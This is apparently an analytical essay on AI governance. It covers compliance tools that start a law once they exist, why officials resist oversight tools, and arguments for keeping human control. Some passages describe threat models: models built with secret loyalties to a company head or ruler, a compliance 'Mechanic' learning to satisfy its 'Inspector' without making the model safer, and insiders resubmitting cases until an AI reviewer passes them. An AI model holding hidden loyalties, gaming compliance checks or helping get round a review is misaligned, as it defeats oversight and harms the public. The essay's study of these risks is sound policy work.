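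The European Commission proposed a similar arrangement in November 2025, but the start date depended on technical standards and other compliance aids rather than AI tools. The AI Act's high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months, depending on the type of system, after the Commission confirmed that these aids were available (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The latest possible dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An association of small businesses supported linking the start date to the aids, but CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, preferred to make those two dates fixed deadlines. The EU has since approved a delay, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes partly to problems with the standards.

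Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who hosted the podcast, asked why Silicon Valley would build a tool that brings a regulation into force. O'Keefe answered that companies would probably break antitrust law if they agreed to hold it back. Outsiders could also build it on top of existing models, including openly available ones that are not far behind the best. Frazier added that governments could pay for it. These are good answers for a tool that writes reports, but a tool that tests for dangerous biological knowledge may need access to models that developers restrict. The paper recommends giving compliance firms early access to such technology.

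### If the danger comes first

The paper states that a trigger could leave the public unprotected if models became dangerous before a qualifying tool existed. O'Keefe and Frazier reply in their shorter article that AI too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk than AI that can automate it, at least for risks that grow with general ability.

This is plausible for many risks, but attacks and compliance work demand different levels of reliability. An attacker can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, while the tool in the sample law has to be right 99 times out of 100 and cost no more than $10,000. A model could therefore be useful to criminals well before any model was accurate enough to satisfy the secretary. A specialised biology model might also be dangerous without being any good at compliance. O'Keefe accepts that triggers make most sense where the compliance tool will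 arrive before the catastrophe it could have prevented, and leaves legislators to judge when that is so. The paper's pathogen law is a doubtful candidate by this standard. A later section discusses when tools are likely to arrive relative to dangers.

Rozenshtein pointed out that regulators have often set requirements without waiting for the technology to meet them. California told carmakers to cut emissions by a future date, sometimes before the necessary technology existed, and left them to develop it. Frazier conceded that a trigger favours delay, but thinks AI is close enough to automating compliance that the delay would be short. O'Keefe worries more about delay, but defends the trigger because he thinks the usual alternative is that legislatures do nothing. A law that will start when AI reaches a milestone is a firmer commitment than a promise to revisit the matter.

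### Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball would wait for reasons that would remain even if compliance became cheaper. He was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He expects AI to become powerful, and in a September 2025 interview with Wiblin he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%.

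Ball's main concern is *path dependence*, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. An early rule affects which companies survive and which institutions gain power, and it may be hard to reverse. He gives the example of open-source models, which anyone can download and run. These models might stop a few AI companies from becoming far too powerful, so a rule that made them harder to release could help create the concentration of power he fears. He also accepts that open-source models might turn out to be a terrible idea. Nobody knows yet, and he thinks government should avoid ambitious steps until it knows more.

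The technology could change too. Future models might learn on the job by updating their parameters or by processing much more text at once, and Ball thinks each method would need a completely different kind of governance. He also expects professions to capture a central AI regulator and use it to protect their jobs. He says people may act on uncertain forecasts in their own lives, but a government needs much more confidence in a forecast before imposing it on millions of others.

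Ball makes exceptions for threats that experts can already define, such as future computers that could break today's encryption, and for specific technical measures in biosecurity and cybersecurity. He also supports transparency rules and whistleblower protections, because they would help in almost any future. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. A year later he supported its successor, SB 53, after the abilities of new reasoning models impressed him.

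A trigger addresses only some of these concerns. It postpones the cost of a law, but legislators still have to decide today which models and dangers the law will cover. The sample law bases this decision partly on the money spent on training, whereas Ball expects thresholds based on training compute to become outdated and would prefer to select companies by their research spending. Frazier thinks automated compliance would make such mistakes easier to correct, since firms could switch to new rules without rebuilding their operations. That is convincing for reporting duties, but cheaper reporting would not bring back an open-source developer that an early rule had driven out of business.

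Ball's approach has its own weakness because it relies on someone acting once the problem becomes clear. He changed his mind about California's bills within about a year, but a divided legislature may take much longer to act. A trigger is meant to reduce that delay by settling the law in advance.

### Cheap reports and safer models

A company can file an accurate report at almost no cost and leave a dangerous model unchanged. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want software to fix the problems it finds. They cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost, but they care more about speed. AI systems change so often that a human assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished.

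The design has two parts, an *Inspector* and a *Mechanic*. The Inspector continually checks whether an AI system complies with the law. If it finds, for example, that some training data contains too many errors, it identifies the dataset and the legal provision, and passes both to the Mechanic. The Mechanic corrects the data, retrains the model if necessary and calls the Inspector again, until the Inspector finds no violation. If that never happens, the software could pause the AI system. A developer could run the Mechanic while an auditor or regulator ran the Inspector, so outsiders could check compliance without seeing everything.

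Marino and Lane offer a blueprint for such a system but have not built or tested one. They list serious obstacles. An Inspector that lacks a relevant fact may pass a system that breaks the law, and its facts may come from unverified suppliers. Existing software examines either documents or models and data, but not all three together. Researchers do not yet know how to comply with some legal requirements or how to measure compliance with them, and other cases may have no clear answer.

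The loop could also teach the Mechanic to satisfy the Inspector without making the model safer. Rozenshtein raised the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Frazier was not very worried, because a firm that uses a compliance tool gets no reward for changing its behaviour. But the paper proposes such rewards, including fewer inspections and a presumption of innocence. It would deny them to firms that deceive the tool, which helps only if someone can detect the deception. O'Keefe was more cautious and said AI might exploit a badly chosen measure more aggressively than people do, although it could also help regulators choose better ones.

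Cheap compliance also would not necessarily win over the largest developers. Rozenshtein observed that paperwork hardly affects their finances, and that they may object to what a rule stops them from doing. O'Keefe would welcome an open argument about those objections once the cost of paperwork is no longer an issue. Automated compliance could therefore remove a start-up's main reason to oppose a safety rule without removing OpenAI's or Google's.

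## The case that governments will resist

A government may turn down a governance tool that is cheap and works well, just as a large developer may oppose a safety rule that would cost little to follow. The tool could leave the officials who have to approve it worse off, even if the public gained. People who expect governments to adopt such tools late or never often point to old computers and slow purchasing, which money and effort can fix. Officials' incentives are harder to change, and a better tool can give some officials more reason to resist it.

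### Unable or unwilling

Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (Forethought, 2025) lists obstacles to government adoption of AI, mainly in the US federal government. Agencies have few technical staff, too little money and convoluted purchasing procedures. Their computer systems are old, exchange data badly and must meet high security standards. Much of the material an AI system would need is sensitive or still on paper, and each office has its own rules for handling data. Legal requirements slow adoption further. The paper also lists "poorly aligned incentives", because staff and agencies gain little by modernising, saving money or doing their work better, and so avoid the risk of trying something new.

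Most of Vaintrob's remedies deal with the practical obstacles. She proposes paying technical staff more, hiring them faster, writing standard contracts for AI products and letting one agency rely on another's security approval. These measures would help agencies get the AI tools they want, but would not persuade officials who do not want them.

If the tool were free, had already passed its security review and came with trained staff, an agency that had lacked only the means would start using it, but an unwilling one would find another reason to wait. In practice, a director who does not want software searching her agency's records can let the security review drag on for two years, and few outsiders could tell her reluctance from ordinary delay.

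### Blame for failure, little credit for success

Political scientists have long explained this kind of caution as blame avoidance. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward matters off the agenda, look for scapegoats, pass decisions to someone else or join whichever side is winning. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, added that policymaking dominated by attacks on opponents usually ends in stalemate.

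Weaver wrote about politicians, but the bias could also affect the officials who would use governance tools, because they answer to politicians. In an invented example, the head of a testing agency is considering a tool that searches developers' logs for dangerous behaviour. If she adopts it, she gains 1 point for running a more efficient office. But there is a 5% chance that the tool will fail badly, for instance by clearing a model that criminals then use to shut down a hospital, and she would then lose 50 points from the blame. Her expected score is 1 − (0.05 × 50) = −1.5 if she adopts the tool and 0 if she doesn't, so she declines. The public might gain far more than it lost from the tool, but she does not count that gain.

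An official loses nothing by declining the tool, even though her agency will still miss dangerous models and may miss more of them without it, because nobody can show that the tool would have caught a particular one. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the same imbalance among judges who set bail. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved well, because he had no opportunity to offend.

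When a tool fails, people look for someone to hold responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, links its idea of "blame leakage" to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone". In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame for a machine's failure. At a testing agency, that person would probably be whoever signed the approval.

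Officials might try to reduce their exposure to blame by buying a tool instead of building one. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025) found that public bodies do not escape responsibility for discrimination by delegating to AI, but that citizens hold them more responsible when the algorithm was developed in-house. This incentive to buy is awkward for AI governance because the companies best able to supply a tool are often the ones the purchasing agency supervises.

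### AI advice as cover against blame

Shulman expects AI advice to change this calculation. He told 80,000 Hours that politicians could cite the advice to deflect some of the blame for controversial decisions. In his Covid example, an official who paid early for a vaccine that then failed would have been embarrassed, while one who bought too little of a good vaccine might never have had to answer for it. If everyone had known that an honest AI adviser recommended buying more, refusing would have been riskier for the official.

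Suppose that the tool's advice is public, and that if the head of the testing agency ignores it, she has a 10% chance of being blamed, which she values at −30 points. Her expected loss from declining the tool is now 0.10 × 30 = 3 points, while her expected loss from adopting it is still 1.5. She therefore adopts it, even though the tool has not improved.

Albright's evidence from Kentucky suggests that official recommendations can change decisions even when they contain no new information. Judges there set bail over the phone in a few minutes, after a court officer described the case. The officer could also report the defendant's risk rating (low, moderate or high) from a points checklist much simpler than modern AI. In June 2011 a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The checklist stayed the same, so if recommendations mattered only as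 information, judges who already used the ratings should have decided cases as before.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Her comparison group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of that rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored the ratings and now had to consider them. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

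Her explanation is that the recommendation reduced the criticism a judge would face for a visible mistake. Suppose that money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and that a judge receives 1 point of criticism for each detention and 10 for each crime by someone the judge released. Setting money bail then brings an expected 0.5 points of criticism, so the judge releases only defendants with less than a 5% chance of offending (10 × 0.05 = 0.5). If pointing to the recommendation halves the criticism for a crime to 5 points, the judge will release anyone with less than a 10% chance.

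The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though "flight risk" was enough, and some may have followed the legislature's wishes.

Survey experiments give much less support to the idea that advice protects officials. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, told Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who later killed a pedestrian. In some versions an algorithm had recommended probation, in others it had recommended prison, and in others the judge had decided alone. In the first two samples, respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about 9% more than one who had no advice, and a judge who overruled it about 6% more. Neither difference was statistically significant in a third sample. Advice from a probation officer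 had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm.

Some respondents seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to do her own job. But when the judge overruled the algorithm, the respondents who trusted experts most blamed her about 33% more than those who trusted experts least, as Shulman would expect. Most of the sample did not trust experts enough to blame the judge more for overruling the algorithm.

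These findings are compatible with Albright's if officials act on the blame they expect, whatever the average voter would think. An official's career may depend on a minister, a committee chair or a newspaper editor. Albright cites a case in Milwaukee where a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained that the bail had not matched the risk assessment, and there were calls to remove the district attorney. The Kentucky recommendation also came from the state legislature, which protects a judge from blame better than software she has chosen herself. A testing agency's staff might therefore be more willing to rely on a tool if the legislature had told them to use it.

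Officials also have older ways of sharing blame. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when someone followed selfish advice, people shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI adviser, by about two points, but punished the decision-maker no less for following a human. An official who wants someone else to blame may do just as well with a consultant. Trying to shift blame may even hurt elected leaders. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found that executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it.

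### When the cover fails

In the example, AI advice could lead the official to adopt the tool in two ways. First, it could reduce the blame she faces if she follows it and things go wrong, but the blame would have to fall from 50 points to less than 20 for this alone to make adopting the tool worthwhile. Ozer and colleagues found no sign of a reduction that large. Second, ignoring the advice could count against her, but only if the advice is likely to become public and the people who judge her trust it.

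| Situation | Adopt | Decline | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public advice | −1.5 | 0 | Decline |
| Advice is public and trusted | −1.5 | −3 | Adopt |
| Advice is public, but only 40% of her critics trust it | −1.5 | −1.2 | Decline |
| Her critics trust the advice, but it has only a 30% chance of becoming public | −1.5 | −0.9 | Decline |

The table is based on the assumption that the penalty for ignoring advice is proportional to the share of her critics who trust it multiplied by the chance that it becomes public. She adopts the tool only if that product exceeds 50%. If 70% of her critics trust the advice and it has a 70% chance of becoming public, the product is 49% and she still declines.

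Shulman's argument also requires someone outside the agency to run the tool. If only the agency can run it, officials can decline to use it, and there will be no advice for them to ignore. A newspaper or a parliamentary committee could put pressure on them by asking a similar system the same question. In AI governance, however, outsiders will often lack the evidence, because developers' logs are confidential and the American threshold for covered models is classified. Without that evidence, an outside system might give a different answer, which the agency could dismiss as uninformed.

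### Findings that leaders would rather not hear

A leader who controls an adviser AI can keep its findings secret. Shulman himself worries that societies will stop AI from improving their understanding because some people dislike the results. He expects accurate AI to contradict every political, religious and philosophical ideology on at least one point, so every government would have some reason to suppress it.

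Suppose a president has promised that a new model will transform the economy and has pressed agencies to buy it. An AI adviser then estimates that the model is likely to help criminals attack power companies. If the finding becomes public, the president loses credit for the promise and has to explain the purchases. He could instead order a second review, narrow the question or classify the answer.

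Shulman's main reply is that leaders want results that keep them in power. A president who ignored the warning might face a blackout before the next election, so he has good reason to want accurate advice. That gives him a reason to obtain the advice, but not to publish it. He can read the warning in private, delay the purchases quietly and announce only the findings that suit him. His decisions may improve, but the public cannot use the advice to judge him, and the officials below him cannot cite it to defend their own decisions.

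Some governments might prefer inaccurate advice even in private. Shulman points out that managing information to shape people's opinions and loyalties is already official doctrine in China and North Korea. He imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AI systems weaken their users' faith and others strengthen it. They might quickly decide to allow only the systems that strengthen faith, and to use those systems themselves.

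Shulman's comparison of honest AI to science gives a good reason to doubt that governments will suppress or reject accurate advice forever. Powerful groups also resisted science, but its methods spread because they produced discoveries that worked. A government with bad information should likewise make damaging mistakes that its rivals avoid. The argument is weaker for a single warning, which a president needs to hide only until the election or the launch.

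### Agencies, discretion and territory

The staff who would work with a governance tool can lose discretion, status and jurisdiction. Brayne and Christin (2021) studied how police and criminal courts responded to predictive algorithms. Staff feared that the software would make their skills less valuable and let managers watch them more closely, and they resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring the data. Brayne and Christin conclude that the algorithms moved discretion to less visible, and therefore less accountable, parts of the organisation rather than removing it.

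An even simpler way for officials to resist a tool is to ignore it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of a researcher's interviews with 23 judges and other legal officials in a US state whose courts were supposed to use a tool for predicting reoffending. Judges routinely ignored it, and some officials did not know that it applied to their courtrooms. Interviewees called it "useless" and "a waste of time". They may have been protecting their discretion, or the tool may have been bad. Officials can also have principled reasons for wanting a human to make a decision.

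Kentucky's judges had a more specific reason to be suspicious. Before the new law, 32% of defendants received lenient bail, but the law recommended it for about 90%. Albright calculates that to match the judges' existing practice, the law would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4 on the checklist. The legislature chose scores below 14. The same predictions could have supported either cut-off, so the choice reflected how lenient the legislature wanted judges to be. An AI tool that flags dangerous models would also need a threshold, and whoever set it would largely decide how many companies an inspector had to confront. An inspector could object to that threshold without objecting to the use of AI.

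Agencies also defend their territory against one another. Shulman's story of the CDC and its failed Covid test is partly about an agency protecting its role. His adviser AI could tell a president which regulation to cancel or which official to replace. A president might welcome this, but the agency would see it as a threat. Yet the adviser would rely on that agency for much of its information.

Shulman thinks advanced AI would be very good at working out what was happening at lower levels from mixed data and reports. It might notice that two offices had given contradictory accounts, or that a laboratory had ordered no supplies for tests it claimed to have run. But if staff responded like those Brayne and Christin observed, they would record less, or record it in a less useful form. Staff at an agency that tests AI models could do this easily, since they decide which tests to run and how to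 describe the results.

### Courts, legislatures and citizens

Incumbents benefit when few people have time to check what they do. A legislative committee with five staff can study only a handful of an agency's decisions in a year. With good AI tools, it could read every decision to clear a model for release, compare each with the test results, and list those where the agency ignored its own evidence. Vaintrob's list of possible federal uses of AI includes similar systems, which would identify waste or corruption and report it to congressional committees with recommendations.

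Shulman goes further, expecting AI to make checking so cheap that a watchdog organisation could test a billion claims, and at least every major government decision could receive the scrutiny that investigative journalists now give to a few. Citizens would benefit, but incumbents would lose the ability to make bad decisions unnoticed. Incumbents also control the records these systems would need, and often the budgets of those who would use the systems. A government could support AI oversight in principle while refusing to release those records.

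The executive branch could also adopt AI and leave the bodies that check it without any. A president's staff might then write rules faster than Congress could read them. Vaintrob warns that the balance of power within the US government could shift if some parts of it used AI well and others had little expertise. This could happen without anyone planning it, because an office that can handle more work tends to take on more responsibility.

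Shulman wants AI to check leaders even more directly. If AI systems come to do most of the work of armies and police forces, he wants them to refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. Changing their rules would require broad agreement, perhaps from a supermajority of legislators. A president who supported this would be giving up a power that a less scrupulous successor might abuse, but that he might want for himself.

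Incumbents sometimes accept such limits. Shulman observes that democracies avoid coups largely because each side expects to do better by following the rules, and losing parties expect decent treatment and another chance to win. A governing party that thought it might lose the next election could therefore want strong AI oversight in place before its opponents took over, though a party that expected to stay in power for decades would have much less reason to want it.

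### States under outside verification

When an outside body verifies a treaty, a state loses some freedom of action, such as the ability to secretly start a project or move computing power to military use. In return it learns what its rivals are doing, so it has more to gain than an official who is only being audited.

Suppose a state values reliable information about a rival's compliance at 10 points. If it intends to comply, it loses 4 points from inspections, mostly because inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets. An AI inspector that reliably revealed only whether the state complied might reduce this loss to 1 point. The state would accept inspections in either case, but the AI inspector would raise its net gain from 6 points to 9.

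A state that wants to keep the option of cheating, however, has a reason to resist better inspections. If it would lose 16 points by being unable to hide a secret project, and human inspectors would catch the project half the time, its expected loss from inspections is 8 points and it might still sign. An AI inspector that caught the project 90% of the time would raise the expected loss to 14.4 points, more than the treaty is worth to the state. Better verification would attract states that mean to comply and drive away those that do not. The agreement might then be more reliable, but it could leave out the states that most needed inspecting.

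A government's intentions can also change after it signs an agreement. Shulman wants AI systems that several countries might develop together to follow the agreed terms, even if one member tries to turn them to its own advantage. That would protect the other members, but a system might then refuse a request from a government in crisis that had helped pay for it. Countries with a lead in AI would give up the most freedom, and may also be reluctant to share their models. The US government's opposition to international AI regulation fits this pattern, although a general dislike of regulation would also explain it.

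### Tools that extend power and tools that check it

Governments may therefore resist tools that check their power, while welcoming those that extend it. The same software can do either, depending on who receives its findings. Vaintrob suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, could use AI to monitor compliance automatically. The bureau would probably be glad to know more about the companies it regulates. But its leaders would have reason to object if the system also sent Congress a list of violations the bureau had decided not to pursue.

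China's use of AI against corruption shows how one part of a government can want a tool that another part fears. Chen's 2019 article for the South China Morning Post, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, described a system that compared data about the work and private lives of millions of government employees. The system ran in only 30 counties and cities but had helped catch 8,721 officials, and officials resisted it. They may have had motives besides protecting themselves. A researcher on the project, in a comment highlighted by the news site Futurism, said that the system was usually right but could not explain well how it had identified someone as corrupt.

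The central authorities have since promoted AI for similar work. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* (2026) describes guidelines that followed Xi Jinping's call in January 2025 to expand the country's anti-corruption tools. In Zhejiang province, AI flagged possible misconduct in several public tenders. Investigators then detained the administrator of a state-owned asset and found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes from bidders. Using AI to expose local officials reduces their freedom but gives the leaders above them more control.

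Officials who stand to lose from an AI tool may resist it, but a government can still adopt it if someone with authority over those officials wants it. A minister can impose it on an agency, and a legislature can impose it on a minister by law. National leaders have no superior, so a tool that checks them depends on courts, legislatures or voters with enough power to insist on it.

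## The case that governments should keep control in human hands

An official who rejects an AI governance tool to protect her own position may still be right to reject it. Four arguments for caution would apply even if every official were selfless. They concern the companies that supply the tools, the people who can refuse a leader's unlawful orders, the reasons governments have to listen to citizens, and the duty to explain decisions. All four support leaving decisions to people, but they do not justify keeping inspectors out, because inspectors can be human.

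### Buying tools from the companies under review

An AI regulator has to supervise the companies that build the most capable models, and those companies also sell to governments. In January 2025 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot that US agencies can run in their existing cloud systems. If an agency used such a product to examine OpenAI's next model, its judgement would depend on the company it was examining. In Forethought's paper on the adoption gap, Vaintrob warns that growing reliance on AI may weaken the government's oversight of AI companies, especially if agencies automate critical work and only a few suppliers remain.

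This could happen even if the supplier never cheated. When software reads developers' logs every day, the staff who used to read them lose practice or leave, and after some years nobody at the agency can tell what the software misses. The agency also loses bargaining power. If California's regulator could shut down a model in an emergency, but used software running on that model to monitor every other developer, a shutdown order would disable the agency's own monitoring. A supplier that knew this would have less reason to fear the order. Deliberate manipulation would be worse. Vaintrob notes that officials might unknowingly rely on systems whose behaviour someone had shaped to advance an agenda, and detecting such hidden loyalties is a hard technical problem.

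The obvious reply is that governments should employ their own experts and buy from several companies. Vaintrob wants agencies to have staff who can build some tools in-house, choose between products and test them independently. Those staff would have to keep doing part of the work by hand, and reading a small sample of logs would tell them little. If 1% of logs contain a real problem and staff read 50 out of every 1,000, they will find a problem in only about 40% of batches of 1,000 logs. To learn how much the software misses, they would have to plant problems and see how many it finds.

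An agency with in-house expertise could keep judging its suppliers, which answers the argument wherever a government will pay for that expertise. The small teams in Brussels and Washington suggest that governments have so far paid for little of it. Buying from several companies answers only part of the argument. It lets an agency avoid reviewing OpenAI with OpenAI's software, and it makes a threat to withdraw service less serious. But all the suppliers may prefer lighter regulation, and models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

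Refusing AI altogether would not make a regulator independent either. Vaintrob argues that a government without AI expertise becomes more vulnerable to private influence and may later adopt the technology in a hurry during a crisis, when it has less bargaining power.

### Officials who can refuse

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, explained the danger of no longer needing people who can refuse to help in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours. Anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon needs many people to cooperate, and their ability to refuse limits how outrageous the project can be. Hadshar expects this limit to disappear once a small group can have AI systems do the work.

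An invented example shows how much the number of people matters. A governor wants to use his state's AI rules to shut down a company that supports his opponent, and 50 officials would have to take part. If each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, and they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). If software does the work of 45 of them, the chance that the other five all go along rises to about 77%.

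Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that relying on human soldiers and police limits how much harm a government can do to its population. If it harms the people its soldiers come from too much, the soldiers might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance might let a state stop unrest before it put any pressure on the government.

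Hadshar describes two ways someone might exploit this. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty to himself into models that the government then adopts. A head of state could fill the army with AI systems loyal to him personally, then cancel elections and stay in power.

Keeping people in these jobs protects the public only if they can refuse orders without being dismissed, and that is becoming harder in the United States. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the Supreme Court, on 29 June 2026, overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The executive branch has also reclassified some career officials so that it can dismiss them at will. A president who can replace anyone who objects has less need for AI to ensure that orders are carried out.

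One answer is Shulman's proposal for military and police AI that refuses illegal orders, under rules that nobody could change without broad approval. Such a system would have no career or family that a leader could threaten, but its copies would not refuse independently of one another. Fifty copies of one model will nearly always respond alike, so anyone who manages to alter the model removes the 50 separate chances of an objection that human officials would provide. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient. Binding AI to the law therefore answers only part of the argument for human control. It would answer the rest only if no leader could get around the approval rule, and a leader planning a coup already intends to break rules.

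### Rules that the next government inherits

Binding AI to the law requires turning the law into tests that software can apply. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that a later government could exploit those tests. His mathematical model divides an executive's possible actions into clearly permissible, clearly impermissible and disputed ones. A compliance procedure then passes or flags each action. Officials can defend the results only if they are consistent and documented, but consistency also lets insiders learn where the boundary between passed and flagged actions lies, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface".

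In the model, one government builds the procedure and another inherits it. The successor may be autocratic, in which case it weighs what it can gain by eroding democracy against the risk that others will detect, contest and reverse its actions. Peterson's example is an executive who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. With human staff, he would have to persuade many officers to read the rules selectively and give consistent justifications, and any of them might leak. If a language model does the review, his officials can produce justifications in bulk and revise each submission until it passes. A dubious case with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt has a 96% chance of passing at least once in 30 attempts.

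The model also complicates the case for auditing. Better records and more standardised rules reduce abuse at first, because they expose blatant violations. Once those violations are rare, further record-keeping and standardisation can increase the danger, because a bad-faith insider can use them to learn what will pass an audit. Later democratic governments may also struggle to dismantle the system.

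These results are theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that a real government behaves this way. Peterson does not reject auditing or standard procedures, and he acknowledges that insiders can learn any standard procedure, with or without AI. He would judge a safeguard partly by how much it would help a future insider, and his model includes limits on repeated use. In the example, sending a dubious case to an outside reviewer after three failed attempts would reduce its chance of getting past the software to 27%.

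Hadshar puts more hope in the institutions that check the executive. She would ensure that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists also had the most advanced AI. A court could then compare all 30 versions of a submission to see what had changed. This addresses the concern that an executive with AI could act faster than anyone could follow. It only partly addresses the concern about refusal, because a court that finds an order unlawful still needs someone to carry out its ruling.

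Hadshar worries that many remedies would shift power without making it less concentrated. Audits for secret loyalties could prevent a coup by an AI company, but they would also stop a well-intentioned company from giving itself a way to disable its models if a government misused them. Government oversight of AI companies makes a company coup less likely but abuse by the government easier. When Qureshi asked whether people should trust AI companies or governments with more power if they had to choose, Hadshar said there was no robust answer.

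### States that need their citizens less

A state could also stop serving its citizens without a coup or any unlawful order. Kulveit, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and their co-authors argue that governments stay responsive partly because of elections and also, less visibly, because they need people to do the work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws without force. The historian Charles Tilly, whom they cite, saw this dependence as a major reason states became more inclusive. A state that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

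If AI did most of the work, it would also bring in most of the tax. Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending. A school programme that costs 1% of revenue and raises wages and spending by 5% would bring in an extra 4% of revenue, more than it costs. If people's share of revenue fell to 10%, the same programme would bring in only 0.5% and lose money. The government would then have no financial reason to run it, though it might still do so to win votes or because it was the right thing to do.

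Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI tokens, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have spent oil money on citizens' living standards while giving them little say in politics. These two countries better illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less influence. In their worst case, absolute disempowerment, people could no longer secure even basic freedoms.

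Qureshi asked Hadshar why citizens of a democracy would give up rights that earlier generations fought for. Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to abolish the vote. She imagines biased AI systems helping parties choose candidates whom big technology companies like. Those candidates would compete over who offers the best state handouts, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment.

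Tantum Collins, a former White House technology official who has also worked at DeepMind, thinks democracies have already quietly lost some control. In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he compares how many decisions a government makes with how much guidance the public gives it. Governments do far more than they did a century or two ago, but people vote about as often as before, and each ballot carries little information. A choice among eight candidates conveys at most three bits, as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions. If a government makes 1,000 significant decisions between elections, each voter has provided at most three bits to guide all of them. If AI let it make 100,000, each voter would provide a hundredth as much guidance per decision.

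Collins thinks AI could also help solve this problem. Language models might let large numbers of people deliberate together and tell the government much more about what they want. He mentions the Collective Intelligence Project's "alignment assemblies", which ask members of the public what worries them most about AI. He does not expect the United States or Britain to become autocratic in the medium term, but he warns that better ways of listening to citizens may not arrive unless someone invests in them. If they kept pace with the state's growing abilities, they would answer his own argument, but they would only partly answer the argument about dependence, because a government can know exactly what people want and still have little reason to provide it.

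*Position* proposes that legislatures pass a token tax now, while governments still have a reason to look after people. The money could pay for services, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI for its income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state distributes the wealth that AI produces, people who have lost their economic power will depend on the state's goodwill, and the state will gain economic power over them. The researchers admit that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping the process.

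The prediction is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A society whose institutions were failing might not keep building the chip factories and power stations that AI needs. A slow decline would also give voters several elections to react while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may not coordinate in time, because companies can use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

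Even if the prediction is right, it is a weak reason to reject governance tools in particular. Most of the loss would come from companies automating work, and it would happen even if every regulator were human. A state that kept people in government jobs would also have to compete with states that did not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this competition to push governments towards automation.

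### Decisions that someone has to defend

When an agency orders a company to withdraw a product, the company normally expects to learn why, to know which official or body is responsible, and to be able to ask a court to overturn the order. Caputo uses the word *scrutability* for how well outsiders can understand what an agency does, including the reasons and evidence for a decision and who is responsible for it. If the agency could say only that its software had flagged the product, the company might learn neither the basis for the order nor who was responsible for it.

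Courts and the public already struggle to oversee human agencies, because the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for them to tell whether it is doing its job well. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap" and traces it to 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways because judges and legislators could not keep up with the industry. During the Supreme Court's deliberations over a technical dispute about emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

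Courts and legislators have mostly responded by demanding more and more procedure, such as published reasons and a full record of the evidence. Caputo's example is a recent revision of the US limit on fine-particle pollution, which took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule. A court can check that this paperwork exists without being able to judge whether the number is right.

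Caputo proposes using AI to make agencies easier to scrutinise. It could translate technical material for judges and legislators, bring out the assumptions on which a conclusion depends, and let outsiders question a huge record cheaply. He would add three legal rules for agencies that use AI themselves:

- A *Model and System Dossier* would record what each AI system is for, which version the agency used, and how the agency tested and monitored it.
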